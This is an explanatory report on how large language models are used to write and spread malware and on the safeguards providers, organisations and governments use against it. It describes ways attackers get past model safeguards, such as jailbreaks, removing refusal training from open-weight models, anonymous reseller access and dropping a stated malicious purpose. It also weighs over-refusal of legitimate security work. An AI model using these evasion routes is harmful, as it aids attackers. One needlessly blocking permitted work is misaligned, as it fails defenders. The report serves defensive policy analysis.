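# Safeguards against the use of large language models to write and spread malware

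## How language models are used to make and spread malware

A large language model is a program, trained on enormous amounts of text, that produces text in reply to text. Since program code is text, people also use these models to write software. Some people use them to write malware, which is software made to damage, spy on or take over computers without the owner's consent, or to extort money from the owner. Ransomware, for example, encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can charge for the key. Other kinds steal saved passwords or open a "backdoor" through which an outsider can control the machine. Providers, the companies that run the models and sell or give access to them, forbid the use of their models to write malware and try to prevent it. A safeguard is any technical or organisational measure meant to prevent such use.

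### From writing malware to operating it

Someone first has to write the malware, which usually takes a lot of debugging. Then it has to reach a victim. It may arrive as an email attachment or a fake installer, or an intruder may place it by hand after logging in with a stolen password or using an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw in other software. The attacker can then send the malware commands, move to neighbouring machines, copy data out and demand money.

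Models can help at every stage, often with ordinary tasks. The May 2026 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, a periodic report on attackers from Google Threat Intelligence Group, described research and troubleshooting as attackers' most common use of language models, as it is for ordinary users. Some attackers had models work out the staff hierarchies of large companies, a task they could request without mentioning malware. Knowing the hierarchy makes it easier to send a convincing fraudulent email to the right person.

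Many intrusions involve no malware. The security company CrowdStrike reported that 82% of its detections were malware-free, according to TechBriefly (2026), as intruders turn to stolen credentials. A provider whose models refused every request for malicious code would leave much of that activity unaffected.

### Dual use

Defenders need to know most of what malware authors need to know. Security people describe knowledge and tools that are useful to both attackers and defenders as dual use. One example is the port scanner. A networked computer accepts connections on numbered channels called ports, and a port scanner tries them one after another and lists those that respond. An administrator runs one on the company network to find a service that somebody forgot to switch off, and an intruder can run the same program on a stranger's network to find a way in. The difference is whether the owner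 of the network agreed, and a model that receives a request for a port scanner usually has no way to check.

Attackers also download much more powerful tools meant for penetration testers, who attack systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. These tools are open-source frameworks that hand the work to AI agents (models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps). The FBI warned on 13 November 2026 that attackers had been using one of these frameworks, ARTEX, since at least August, according to *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026). Their targets included organisations in finance, government, healthcare and energy.

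### Three routes of misuse

How much a provider can do depends heavily on where the model runs.

In the simplest case, a person asks a hosted model for help. The model runs on the provider's computers, so every prompt and answer passes through them and the whole range of safeguards applies. The provider can train the model to refuse and add a classifier, a smaller automated system that judges whether a prompt, an output or a conversation is harmful. It can also check customers' identities, monitor accounts over weeks and close them. Attackers respond with jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works for a whole class of harmful tasks. According to Google's May report, attackers also buy anonymous access through resellers, which weakens any safeguard tied to an account.

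Some criminals may be taking this first route without knowing it. Criminal forums advertise "independent" models that are supposedly free of any company's rules, but the February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* found that some of these rely on jailbroken commercial services. Buyers may therefore still be sending their prompts to a big provider.

The second route is an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run outside the provider's control. The model comes with the developer's refusal training, but anyone who has the parameters can train that behaviour away. The developer can't close the user's account or screen their traffic. It can only control how it trains and tests the model before release, and whether it releases the parameters at all. Attackers may also run the model on somebody else's computers. ITPro's *We can assume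 that all threat actors are using AI* describes UNC6508, a group that Google links to China, which ran a local model inside cloud environments it had broken into during a campaign against US medical facilities. In such cases, the cloud company and its customer are the ones in a position to notice.

In the third route, the malware itself calls a model while it runs, for instance to generate its next command. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported in November 2025 that such malware had been used in active operations. Unless the attackers host the model themselves, its provider can cut off the account used for the calls.

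Attackers can use commercial and local models together. In November 2026 Google described exploit_agent, a framework its analysts had found on an exposed server. The framework was connected to several leading commercial models and to local ones. An operator with this setup may lose little when one provider closes an account.

People also count ordinary malware disguised as an AI product as "AI malware", which inflates the statistics because it involves no misuse of a model. *AI Adoption Creates New Opportunities for Attackers* (Palmer, 2026) reports that Microsoft's incident response team has uncovered malicious AI applications aimed at organisations that are adopting AI tools. Refusals and classifiers cannot prevent this kind of attack, because the attacker may never have sent a prompt to a model.

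### How common AI-written malware is

Nobody knows what share of malware is written by language models, and some published figures are unreliable. *Large Language Models (LLMs) and Generative AI in Cybersecurity and Privacy* (Ahi and Valizadeh, 2026) gives a projection of 50% of detected threats for 2025, up from 2% in 2021, based on numbers from Cybersecurity Ventures, a market research publisher. The 2021 figure would mean that models helped to write about 1.7 million of the malicious programs detected that year, the year before ChatGPT came out. The paper also uses "LLM-generated" and "LLM-assisted" interchangeably, although they are very different claims, and it is unclear how anyone could have counted such programs.

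Malware written with language models is hard to count. Lindsay Kaye, head of threat intelligence at HUMAN Security, told Zorz (2026), in *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope*, that to her knowledge she had not yet taken apart malware written entirely by AI in her current job. She does see scripts that look machine-written, with a tidy comment on every function and sometimes emojis. But compiling a program into machine instructions removes the comments and much of the other evidence. *MASCOT-Android* (2026) avoids this problem by collecting the original source code of Android malware and running AI-text and AI-code detectors on it, and it does find traces of model assistance. In one file from 2024, though, the detector found 13 traces of a model and still labeled the file "mainly human-written", which could mean that a model polished the code or that the detector made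 mistakes.

The most useful count comes from *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Unit 42 gathered 405 malware samples with some connection to AI, searched for them in records from customers' computers, and found twelve of them (3%). Most of the others were demonstrations by researchers, files that organisations had submitted to test their own defences, or conventional malware that used an AI brand name.

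That 3% is the share of known AI-linked samples that turned up on one company's customers' machines, not the share of all malware that involves a model. Seven of the twelve samples found there were versions of FunkSec, a ransomware strain that several researchers believe a model partly wrote. Unit 42 treats the most widespread sample, a fake recipe application that reached more than 50 organisations, as a case of AI branding used as bait. So a model demonstrably helped to write fewer than twelve of the samples.

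The figure may also be too low. The records from customers' computers end in June 2025, more than a year before publication, so they could not include newer malware. Unit 42 concludes that about 97% of the samples exist only in research collections and test environments, but their absence from one company's records is not enough to establish that.

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About 560 of them (67.3%) had used AI for offensive tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). This figure covers only the people Anthropic caught, and it does not measure how many of them infected anyone with malware.

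Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, said in September 2026 that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". This is an assumption, but a reasonable one given how many other people use AI at work. It is also compatible with Unit 42's low count, since an attacker who uses a model to translate an email or fix a bug leaves no sign of it in the malware.

### What the models add

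The important measure for safeguards is uplift, which is how much more an attacker can do with a model than with the tools they already have. A model that writes a port scanner provides almost no uplift, because good port scanners are free.

The clearest benefit to attackers is speed. ITPro describes a criminal who broke into an organisation's cloud systems and used an AI coding chatbot and a set of agent instructions to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of credentials in less than six hours. The exploit_agent framework was built to turn newly released security patches into working attacks before everyone had installed the patches, and Google says this was the first time it had seen attackers automate both the discovery and the exploitation of flaws without human involvement. It is less clear how well the framework worked. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*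 (Matthews, 2026) notes that Google did not disclose how many organisations the operator successfully attacked, although the server did hold data stolen from victims. Defenders also face many model-written exploits that do not work.

Unit 42 offers FunkSec as another example of speed, with seven builds in six days in January 2025. This is weaker evidence, because a human programmer in a hurry can also produce seven builds in a week.

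Models also make it easier to produce many different malicious programs. In the advertising fraud that Kaye's team investigates, a campaign used to involve tens of apps and now involves hundreds. In June 2026 the security company Huntress recovered a script from a real intrusion that a model had evidently written for that attack, to map the victim's network, as reported in SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026). The rest of the intrusion used familiar methods, beginning with stolen credentials. Antivirus software that compares files with a list of known malware is of little use against a script written for a single attack, and Huntress recommends watching for malicious behaviour instead. Unit 42's results support that advice. It reports that Palo Alto's products, which it has an interest in praising, blocked every sample directed at a customer, and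 that none of the samples needed a new method of detection.

*AI-Generated PowerShell Malware* (2026), a laboratory study, paired real malicious scripts with plain-language descriptions, had models write new versions, and ran the results in a sealed test environment. The new versions often looked quite different from the originals but still behaved as intended. These laboratory results don't show how often criminals use models this way, or whether the scripts would work against a defended network.

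Providers worry most about models helping unskilled people make malware, and the best-documented case is from 2025. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude to develop ransomware and sold it to others. The packages cost $400 to $1,200, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025). Anthropic, which banned the account, judged that the seller was "dependent on AI to develop functional malware" and could not have built or repaired its core parts alone. If that judgement is right, nearly all of the seller's ability to make working ransomware came from AI, and the buyers benefited without using a model themselves.

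By June 2026 Anthropic had concluded from 832 accounts it had banned that technical skill, which models can now supply to anybody, no longer separates low-risk from high-risk attackers. The difference is now orchestration, the ability to organise models into a working operation, as in the espionage campaign that the company disclosed in November 2025.

It is more doubtful whether models let attackers do anything new. Unit 42 wrote in an earlier analysis that it had seen no meaningful shift in capabilities, only AI applied to established techniques. Hultquist similarly said in November 2026 that attackers mostly still go after known, unfixed problems, only faster and on a larger scale. In at least one exception, Google reported in May 2026 an exploit for a previously unknown flaw, the first such exploit it believes criminals developed with AI. They had planned to use it on a mass scale, and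 Google thinks its discovery may have stopped them.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The misuse involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. Apart from one case of distillation (using a model's outputs to train another), none of it involved the Fable or Mythos-class models. This might mean that the safeguards on the stronger models held, that fewer attackers had tried those models, or that Anthropic missed some who had, since a provider can only list the misuse it detects.

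## Choosing a framework and deciding when stronger safeguards are needed

A framework is a written plan for a combination of safeguards, covering which ones to use, who operates them and when to make them stricter. Researchers, companies and governments have published such plans, but for different readers. For example, a security team that wants to catch malware arriving on its network can make little use of a plan meant for a company that sells access to a model.

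*Adapting Cybersecurity Frameworks to Manage Frontier AI Risks*, from the think tank IAPS, describes several ways to look for gaps in a plan. One can check the plan against a list of necessary functions, follow a model from development to use, or start from attackers' techniques. *A Lifecycle Approach to AI Risk Reduction* (Kangeter, 2024) applies the second method to malicious use. For malware, it helps to ask first who can operate each layer of safeguards, which depends on where the model runs.

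### Using models to detect malware

Al-Karaki, Khan and Omar (2024), in *Exploring LLMs for Malware Detection*, start from the worry that language models make malware easier to create and spread. They propose five strategies against it:

1. Train a detection model on disguised malware, such as encrypted or compressed programs, and on artificial samples as well as real ones.
2. Scan code in real time with small models, because large ones are too slow.
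3. Run programs in a sandbox, which is an isolated test environment, and use it to generate new test cases for the detector.
4. Use federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without handing their data to one another.
5. Keep updating the detector as new threats appear.

All five are ways to build or run a better detector. None of them restricts a model that someone asks to write malware, so a provider that adopted all five would still have to decide what its own model should refuse. The real-time scanner comes closest to a provider's safeguard, because a provider could use it to scan its model's output. Otherwise, these methods best suit an antivirus company or an organisation's security team.

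Some of the general advice from Al-Karaki and colleagues is sensible, such as having a human expert make the final decision on whether a threat is real and using the model alongside ordinary antivirus software. They also accept that such detectors will raise false alarms, become outdated as malware changes and give poor explanations for their results.

The evaluation is much weaker. Al-Karaki and colleagues write in their abstract that they demonstrate the effectiveness of their strategies against malware made with language models, but they used invented data. In one example, an attacker interacts four times with one decoy system and three times with another, which gives an "engagement" score of 7. In another, they choose the weights and inputs of a small classifier and calculate an 88% probability that a file is a threat. These examples show how to compute a metric, but nobody ran a detector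 on any malware. The metrics also don't match the strategies very well. For instance, there is no metric for federated training or for the speed of a real-time scan.

One of the metrics would cause problems in practice because it scores a program's risk by adding up a value for each element of its code, so the score rises with length whatever the program does. In the worked example, a program with two suspicious commands and one ordinary loop scores about 1.5. With the same values, a program of only 183 ordinary loops would score just as high.

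Another worked example is simply wrong. It concerns cosine distance, a common way to compare two lists of numbers. The method treats each list as an arrow and compares their directions: the distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the arrows. It is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions. In the example, (0.23, 0.42) describes a cluster in the training data and (0.11, 0.67) describes a file that might be malware. The calculation is:

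1 − (0.23 × 0.11 + 0.42 × 0.67) / (0.479 × 0.679) = 1 − 0.943 ≈ 0.06

Al-Karaki and colleagues report −0.5213, a value that no pair of arrows can produce, and conclude that the file has a low potential for malware. A distance of 0.06 supports the opposite conclusion, because it means that the file closely resembles the cluster. They also wrongly treat a distance near 1 as a perfect match and a distance near −1 as a sign that the file is not malware. By their own formula, a perfect match has a distance of 0. A team that copied their rule would flag files that had nothing in common with known malware and miss near-copies of it.

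The paper presents no evidence about how much malware the five strategies would stop. They may still be good ideas, and security companies use versions of several of them.

### Protecting models on an organisation's own machines

In October 2025, researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States looked at a different problem. More and more organisations keep a language model on their own computers, and an intruder who gets in could use that model instead of bringing tools that antivirus software might recognise. Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues (2025), in *Living Off the LLM*, end with six measures against this:

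- A prompt firewall logs every prompt, blocks those that could be malicious and reports them. The logs include the user, the time and the model's response.
- Output filtering does the same for the model's answers, and blocks generated code that calls on system tools which intruders often abuse.
- Anomaly detection raises an alert when someone asks for an unusual number of scripts, asks questions that look like reconnaissance, or uses the model at odd hours.
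- Tool limits give a model that works as an agent only the tools it needs.
- Usage limits let people switch off code generation if they have no use for it.
- Shared detection rules, in a standard format, let organisations pass on the patterns of abuse they have seen. Network defenders already do this with rules for Snort, a program that looks for attacks in network traffic.

These measures act on the model itself, so they are closer to what a provider does than anything in the 2024 paper. But the organisation, rather than the provider, has to operate them. It needs someone to read the alerts, and it needs to keep the filter and logs where an intruder cannot alter them.

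These safeguards also differ a lot in how much they disrupt ordinary work. An office that uses its model to draft letters can switch off code generation with almost no disruption, and this removes most of what a malware author would want. The output filter is more disruptive. Oesch and colleagues say it should block PowerShell, a standard tool for managing Windows computers, but an administrator may need PowerShell scripts every day. An organisation with such administrators would probably have to exempt them from the filter, even though their accounts are the ones intruders most want.

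Oesch and colleagues propose the six measures without testing them, so it is unknown how many attacks they would catch. The measures also do not help against an attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private machine.

### Tying safeguards to capability

A provider has to decide how strict to be with each new model. Strong safeguards use computing power and block some legitimate work, and they are unnecessary for a model that can barely program. The large AI companies therefore use capability thresholds, which are written descriptions of dangerous things a model might be able to do. They test each model against these thresholds, and when a model seems to have reached one, the company has to add safeguards before release and sometimes during development.

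OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two relevant levels for cybersecurity, High and Critical. The company began preparing for High in late 2025, when its models were improving very quickly at capture-the-flag challenges, hacking exercises where the solver has to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. According to Security Boulevard's *As Capabilities Advance Quickly OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risk* (2025), the company warned that coming models might create working attacks on unknown flaws in very well-defended systems, or make complex intrusions into company and industrial networks easier.

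In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes the safeguards that came with it. OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials. Classifiers watched for suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which had weaker cyber skills. Security professionals who ran into these restrictions could verify their identity to regain access. OpenAI called this approach precautionary. It is a reasonable way to use a threshold, because proof that a model is dangerous might not come until the first serious attack.

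The Critical level has a stricter definition, which OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out. A model reaches it by meeting either of these conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems and build working exploits for them, without human help.
- It can devise new strategies for attacking well-protected targets and carry them out from start to finish, given only a general goal.

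On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to meet this threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into exploits. Its training data might have included the answers, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also found new flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combined them into working attacks.

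OpenAI measured these abilities with the looser restrictions it gives approved defenders. That is the right setting for a threshold test, which should measure what an attacker could do if the safeguards failed.

Because of the Critical designation, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. Safeguards for a Critical model must also cover harmful actions that the model takes without any malicious user. OpenAI trained Astra to be harder to jailbreak and to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers high-risk. On the company's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, so Astra let through about a fifth as many. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work. The general release came on 3 September, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the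 protections in place on that date.

OpenAI set the threshold, ran the tests and decided that the safeguards were sufficient. It also had a strong commercial interest in releasing Astra. The delay is some evidence that the company takes its framework seriously, but outsiders have to rely on its judgement of what counts as sufficient.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is similar. The February 2025 version includes a cyber threshold for models that significantly help with high-impact attacks and cut the cost or resources needed by a factor of ten or more. The company also runs "early warning" tests, which are meant to detect when a model is approaching the threshold. This threshold comes closer to describing uplift than OpenAI's Critical level does, but it is harder to measure because evaluators have to estimate what the attack would have cost without the model.

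The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set formal thresholds for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for automated AI research, but committed only to further study of cyber operations. Anthropic has since controlled access by releasing the same model in different forms. For instance, according to the Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, Claude Fable 5 was the publicly accessible version of Claude Mythos 5.

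Thresholds of this kind are little help in judging the risk of ordinary malware. In Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says*, Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, said that attackers "don't need the most advanced frontier models to cause real harm" and that even mid-tier systems can give them a meaningful advantage. The criminal who used Claude to develop and sell ransomware in 2025, for example, needed a model that could write and repair a fairly conventional program, which takes far less capability than breaking into hardened systems unaided. A provider that waited for its model to reach High before training it to refuse malware requests would have started much too late. It makes more sense to give every model that can write code a basic set of safeguards and use the thresholds to decide when to add more.

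### What governments require

The European Union has the most detailed rules. According to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic risks", track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. Makers of smaller models do not have these duties, even if their models write malware well.

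Providers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) describes as voluntary. According to the Dutch organisation ALLAI (2025), the code singles out four risks for particular attention: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model and harmful manipulation. A provider that signs the code must assess all four, so it can't leave out cyber misuse by deciding that the risk doesn't apply.

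*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes how a provider decides whether a model needs stronger safeguards. The provider writes scenarios of how its model could cause harm and then estimates the risk. It defines tiers of risk, explains which levels it considers acceptable, and describes the safeguards it would need at each tier. It also has to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far. Before putting a model on the market, the provider carries out a full assessment. If the risk is not acceptable, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again.

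The resulting document looks much like the Preparedness Framework, and the provider still chooses the tiers. The main change is that a signatory must send the unredacted framework to the EU's AI Office within five business days of confirming it. It must also review the framework at least once a year, and earlier if it has reason to think its safeguards have become much less effective. A newly discovered jailbreak could be such a reason.

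Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test models itself and order a provider to reduce a risk, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models into compliance if they were already on the market when the rules began to apply in August 2025. The European Commission will focus on checking whether providers that have signed the code follow it, but following it does not conclusively prove that they comply with the Act.

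California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers of frontier models must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. Under the law's narrow definition of catastrophic risk, a single incident must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. If a person uses a model to write ransomware and then runs the extortion personally, the attack would usually fall outside that definition. Developers may cover such misuse in their frameworks anyway, but SB 53 gives them little reason to do so.

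The US federal government has so far asked developers to cooperate. In January 2025 the U.S. AI Safety Institute published the second public draft of its guidance for developers, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, instead directs officials to create a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of models. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and the developer and the government together choose which partners get early access.

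The order rules out a mandatory licence for new models and contains no instructions about what a model should refuse or how a provider should screen requests. It directs the attorney general to give priority to prosecuting, under existing laws, anyone who uses AI to break into or damage computers.

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time but did not publish it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covers and who has been able to read it. The capability threshold is also classified, so outsiders can't tell whether it is stricter or looser than OpenAI's Critical level. A smaller developer could have trouble finding out whether its next model is covered.

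People disagree about how voluntary the arrangement is. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary "in name only". The strongest support for that view is that, days after the order, the government banned foreigners from using Claude Fable 5. A company that saw this happen to a competitor may not feel free to decline an invitation to share its model.

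Six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump in September 2026. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

Neither the EU process nor the executive order sets a maximum violation rate (the share of test prompts to which a model gives a harmful and usable answer), so a provider that wants a limit has to work one out itself.

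### How much several layers add

All the providers' frameworks rely on defence in depth, which means using several imperfect safeguards together so that one can catch what another misses. The table sorts these safeguards by what they examine or limit and by who operates them.

| Layer | What it examines or limits | Who operates it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The request, as the model understands it | The provider, until someone removes it from an open-weight model | OpenAI |
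| Prompt and output filters | The text going in and coming out | The provider, or the organisation that hosts the model | OpenAI; Oesch and colleagues |
| Fallback model | The skill available for a flagged request | The provider | OpenAI |
| Monitoring over time | Patterns across many requests | The provider or the host organisation | OpenAI; Oesch and colleagues |
| Tool and usage limits | What the model can do for anyone | The host organisation | Oesch and colleagues |
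| Malware detection | The finished program | Security companies and potential victims | Al-Karaki and colleagues |

Suppose three layers of safeguards each miss 10% of malicious requests. If their failures are independent, a request that gets past one layer is no more likely than any other to get past the next. The share that gets past all three is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%, which is 100 out of every 100,000 malicious requests.

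If the same requests defeat all three layers, however, 10% get through, or 10,000 out of 100,000, the same as with a single layer.

Real systems probably lie somewhere in between, and even a small overlap can let through many more malicious requests. Suppose 2% of malicious requests defeat all three layers for a shared reason, and the layers fail independently on the rest. Each layer still misses 10% overall, but about 2.05% of requests now get through all three, roughly twenty times the figure for full independence. A fourth layer with the same weakness would only reduce this to about 2.00%, so the provider would do better to find out what those 2% have in common.

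Some layers are more likely to fail together than others. A model trained to refuse and a classifier that reads the prompt both judge the same text, so if one allows a harmless-looking request for a dual-use tool, the other may well allow it too. Monitoring an account over several weeks adds information that neither of them has. Malware detection on the victim's computer doesn't depend on the conversation at all, because it examines what the program does. Providers can't operate that layer for everyone, but because it exists, they have good reason to share what they learn about attackers with security companies.

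Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of the requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests. If a classifier missed 10% of malicious requests independently of the model, 0.85% would get past both. If it missed all the requests that Astra failed to refuse, 8.5% would still get through. Both figures may overstate the harm, since a model can fail to refuse and still give a useless answer. A provider has to test the layers together to find out which figure is closer, because separate scores don't show how often both layers miss the same request.

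The calculations so far assume that each attacker tries only once. If an attacker keeps trying, a 0.1% chance of success per attempt becomes a 63% chance of at least one success over 1,000 independent attempts. If the provider closes the account after 20 attempts, the chance falls to about 2%. Account monitoring is therefore more valuable than its detection rate alone suggests, although attackers who buy access through resellers can regain some of the lost attempts.

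Extra layers also cause more wrongful refusals of legitimate requests. Three layers that each block 1% of legitimate requests will together block almost 3% if their mistakes are independent, but only 1% if they all make the same ones. So the independence that helps a provider stop attackers also makes the system more annoying for legitimate users. For a general chatbot 3% may be tolerable, but a security analyst who asks about malware all day will hit the filters far more often than the average user. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI warned that its safeguards would at first create more friction than it ultimately intended.

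## Writing the policy: which requests to refuse

Before a provider can train a model to refuse malware requests, someone has to write down which ones the model should refuse. A rule of "no malware" is too vague because it could cover a student asking how ransomware encrypts files, a hospital's security team asking for help with a sample from an infected computer, and a criminal asking for a finished program.

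Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes policy development as one layer of the company's work, alongside model training, testing and enforcement. The other layers depend on the policy. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers usually start from a detailed written policy and derive their training examples from it. If the policy doesn't make clear whether a model may analyse a captured malware sample, some people writing examples will treat a refusal as correct, others will treat it as a mistake, and the model will learn from both. Testers can't calculate a violation rate until they agree on which answers are harmful, and the staff who close accounts need a rule to cite when a customer appeals.

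### What the usage policies prohibit

A provider's usage policy tells customers what they may not do with its models. Of the three big providers' policies, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is the most specific on malware. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page that tracks changes to the policy. It bans creating or distributing "malware, ransomware, or other types of malicious code", as well as related activities such as breaking into systems or getting around security software without permission. Anthropic added a section on attacks against computers and networks in September 2025. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) lists malware creation among the risks of models that can act as agents. The current section exempts security research, testing and tool development on systems that the user owns or has permission to test.

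OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in effect since 20 November 2026, prohibit customers from damaging or breaking into other people's systems and property, and give "malicious or abusive cyber activity" as an example. The policies don't use the word "malware", but OpenAI applies this prohibition to it. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) reports that the company banned accounts, apparently linked to Russian-speaking criminal groups, whose users were trying to develop a remote-access trojan and password-stealing programs.

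Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans generating or distributing content that facilitates "spam, phishing, or malware". "Facilitates" could perhaps cover even a textbook chapter, but Google may make exceptions for educational or scientific purposes, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. According to a separate help page, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, the company uses automated systems and human reviewers to find violations. It notifies users of confirmed violations, may restrict their accounts after repeated ones, and considers appeals.

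A general rule like OpenAI's covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet, but a malware analyst can't tell from it whether a particular task is allowed.

Even a detailed usage policy doesn't settle what the model should do with each request. Penetration testers who write custom malware for an authorised test could fall under Anthropic's exception, yet the classifiers on its public models are meant to block their requests. Anthropic therefore states that being blocked is not in itself a sign of a violation. A provider that closed accounts just because they were blocked repeatedly would lose many of its security customers.

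### Anthropic's four categories

When Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 available worldwide again in July 2026, it published a list of what the model's cyber classifiers should and shouldn't block. Anthropic sorted requests into four categories:

| Category | Anthropic's reason | Examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Attackers gain far more than defenders, or the act is plainly criminal or extremely harmful | Developing malware, delivering it, running the servers that control it | Block everything |
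| High-risk dual use | Security professionals do this work, but it imitates an attack | Penetration testing, writing exploits, moving between machines on a network | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | People mostly use it for defence | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but still block a large fraction |
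| Benign use | It improves security, with little or no chance of abuse | Reverse engineering malware, responding to incidents, general explanations | Allow, and treat any block as a probable mistake |

The policy prohibits help with malware at every stage. Development includes writing a new malicious program and improving, modifying or debugging an existing one. Delivery includes phishing emails that carry malware, tampering with software before it reaches its users, and programs that spread by themselves.

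The prohibited category also includes techniques that Anthropic acknowledges defenders regularly use, such as avoiding detection or copying data out of a network, for instance to check whether their own alarms work. Anthropic prohibits them because they can do so much harm and are so common in real attacks. This is a defensible choice for a model that anyone can use, but the prohibition rests on weighing harm against benefit, and it denies help to some legitimate users.

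The categories can be hard to apply. Debugging, for example, is usually benign but prohibited when the program is malware, so a classifier has to infer what the program is for, possibly from a small part of it.

Port scanning and research into a company's staff belong in the low-risk category. Anthropic doesn't consider this category very worrying, but the classifiers still block much of it as part of the safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that Anthropic deliberately has them block.

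Some misuse falls outside the list. A phishing email that delivers malware is prohibited, but a scam email that only tries to get the victim to send money is left to other safeguards, even though the two could be nearly identical.

### Intent, identity and content

A provider can decide whether to refuse a request based on the user's stated purpose, who the user is, or what the answer would enable people to do.

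Stated intent is easy to check but also easy to fake, so a safeguard that relies on it mostly stops criminals who openly say what they plan to do. Linder and colleagues gave three leading models two requests for the same actions, which amounted to collecting stored passwords from a company's cloud account and deleting the logs. All three models refused when the request came with an openly malicious introduction and complied when it didn't, though the harm would have been the same.

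A declared malicious purpose still deserves attention, since few defenders would invent one. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), a help page about fuller access for security professionals, prohibits "any request with stated malicious intent" even from verified users. A sensible policy weighs a stated malicious purpose heavily against a request and gives a stated good purpose much less weight.

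OpenAI has started to consider who is making a request, because the request itself often doesn't reveal its purpose. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 2026) gives the example of someone who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in their code, either to repair the software or to attack it. OpenAI therefore relaxes some restrictions for people it has reason to trust. By June, it was offering vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails, which they could use to study malware, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

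A user's identity adds information that the text of a request lacks, but checking it takes work, and students or hobbyists may have no employer to vouch for them. Somebody can also steal a verified account, or a verified employee can be dishonest. Even a reliable identity check doesn't show that the owner of a particular computer agreed to a test. OpenAI prohibits even trusted users from creating or deploying malware.

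Under a content rule, a request is judged by what the answer would let anyone do, so the rule works for anonymous users and a false cover story doesn't change the result. Its weakness is dual use, since a tool such as a port scanner is useful to both attackers and defenders. For requests of this kind, policy writers can at best estimate whether allowing them does more good than harm overall.

### A framework for judging content

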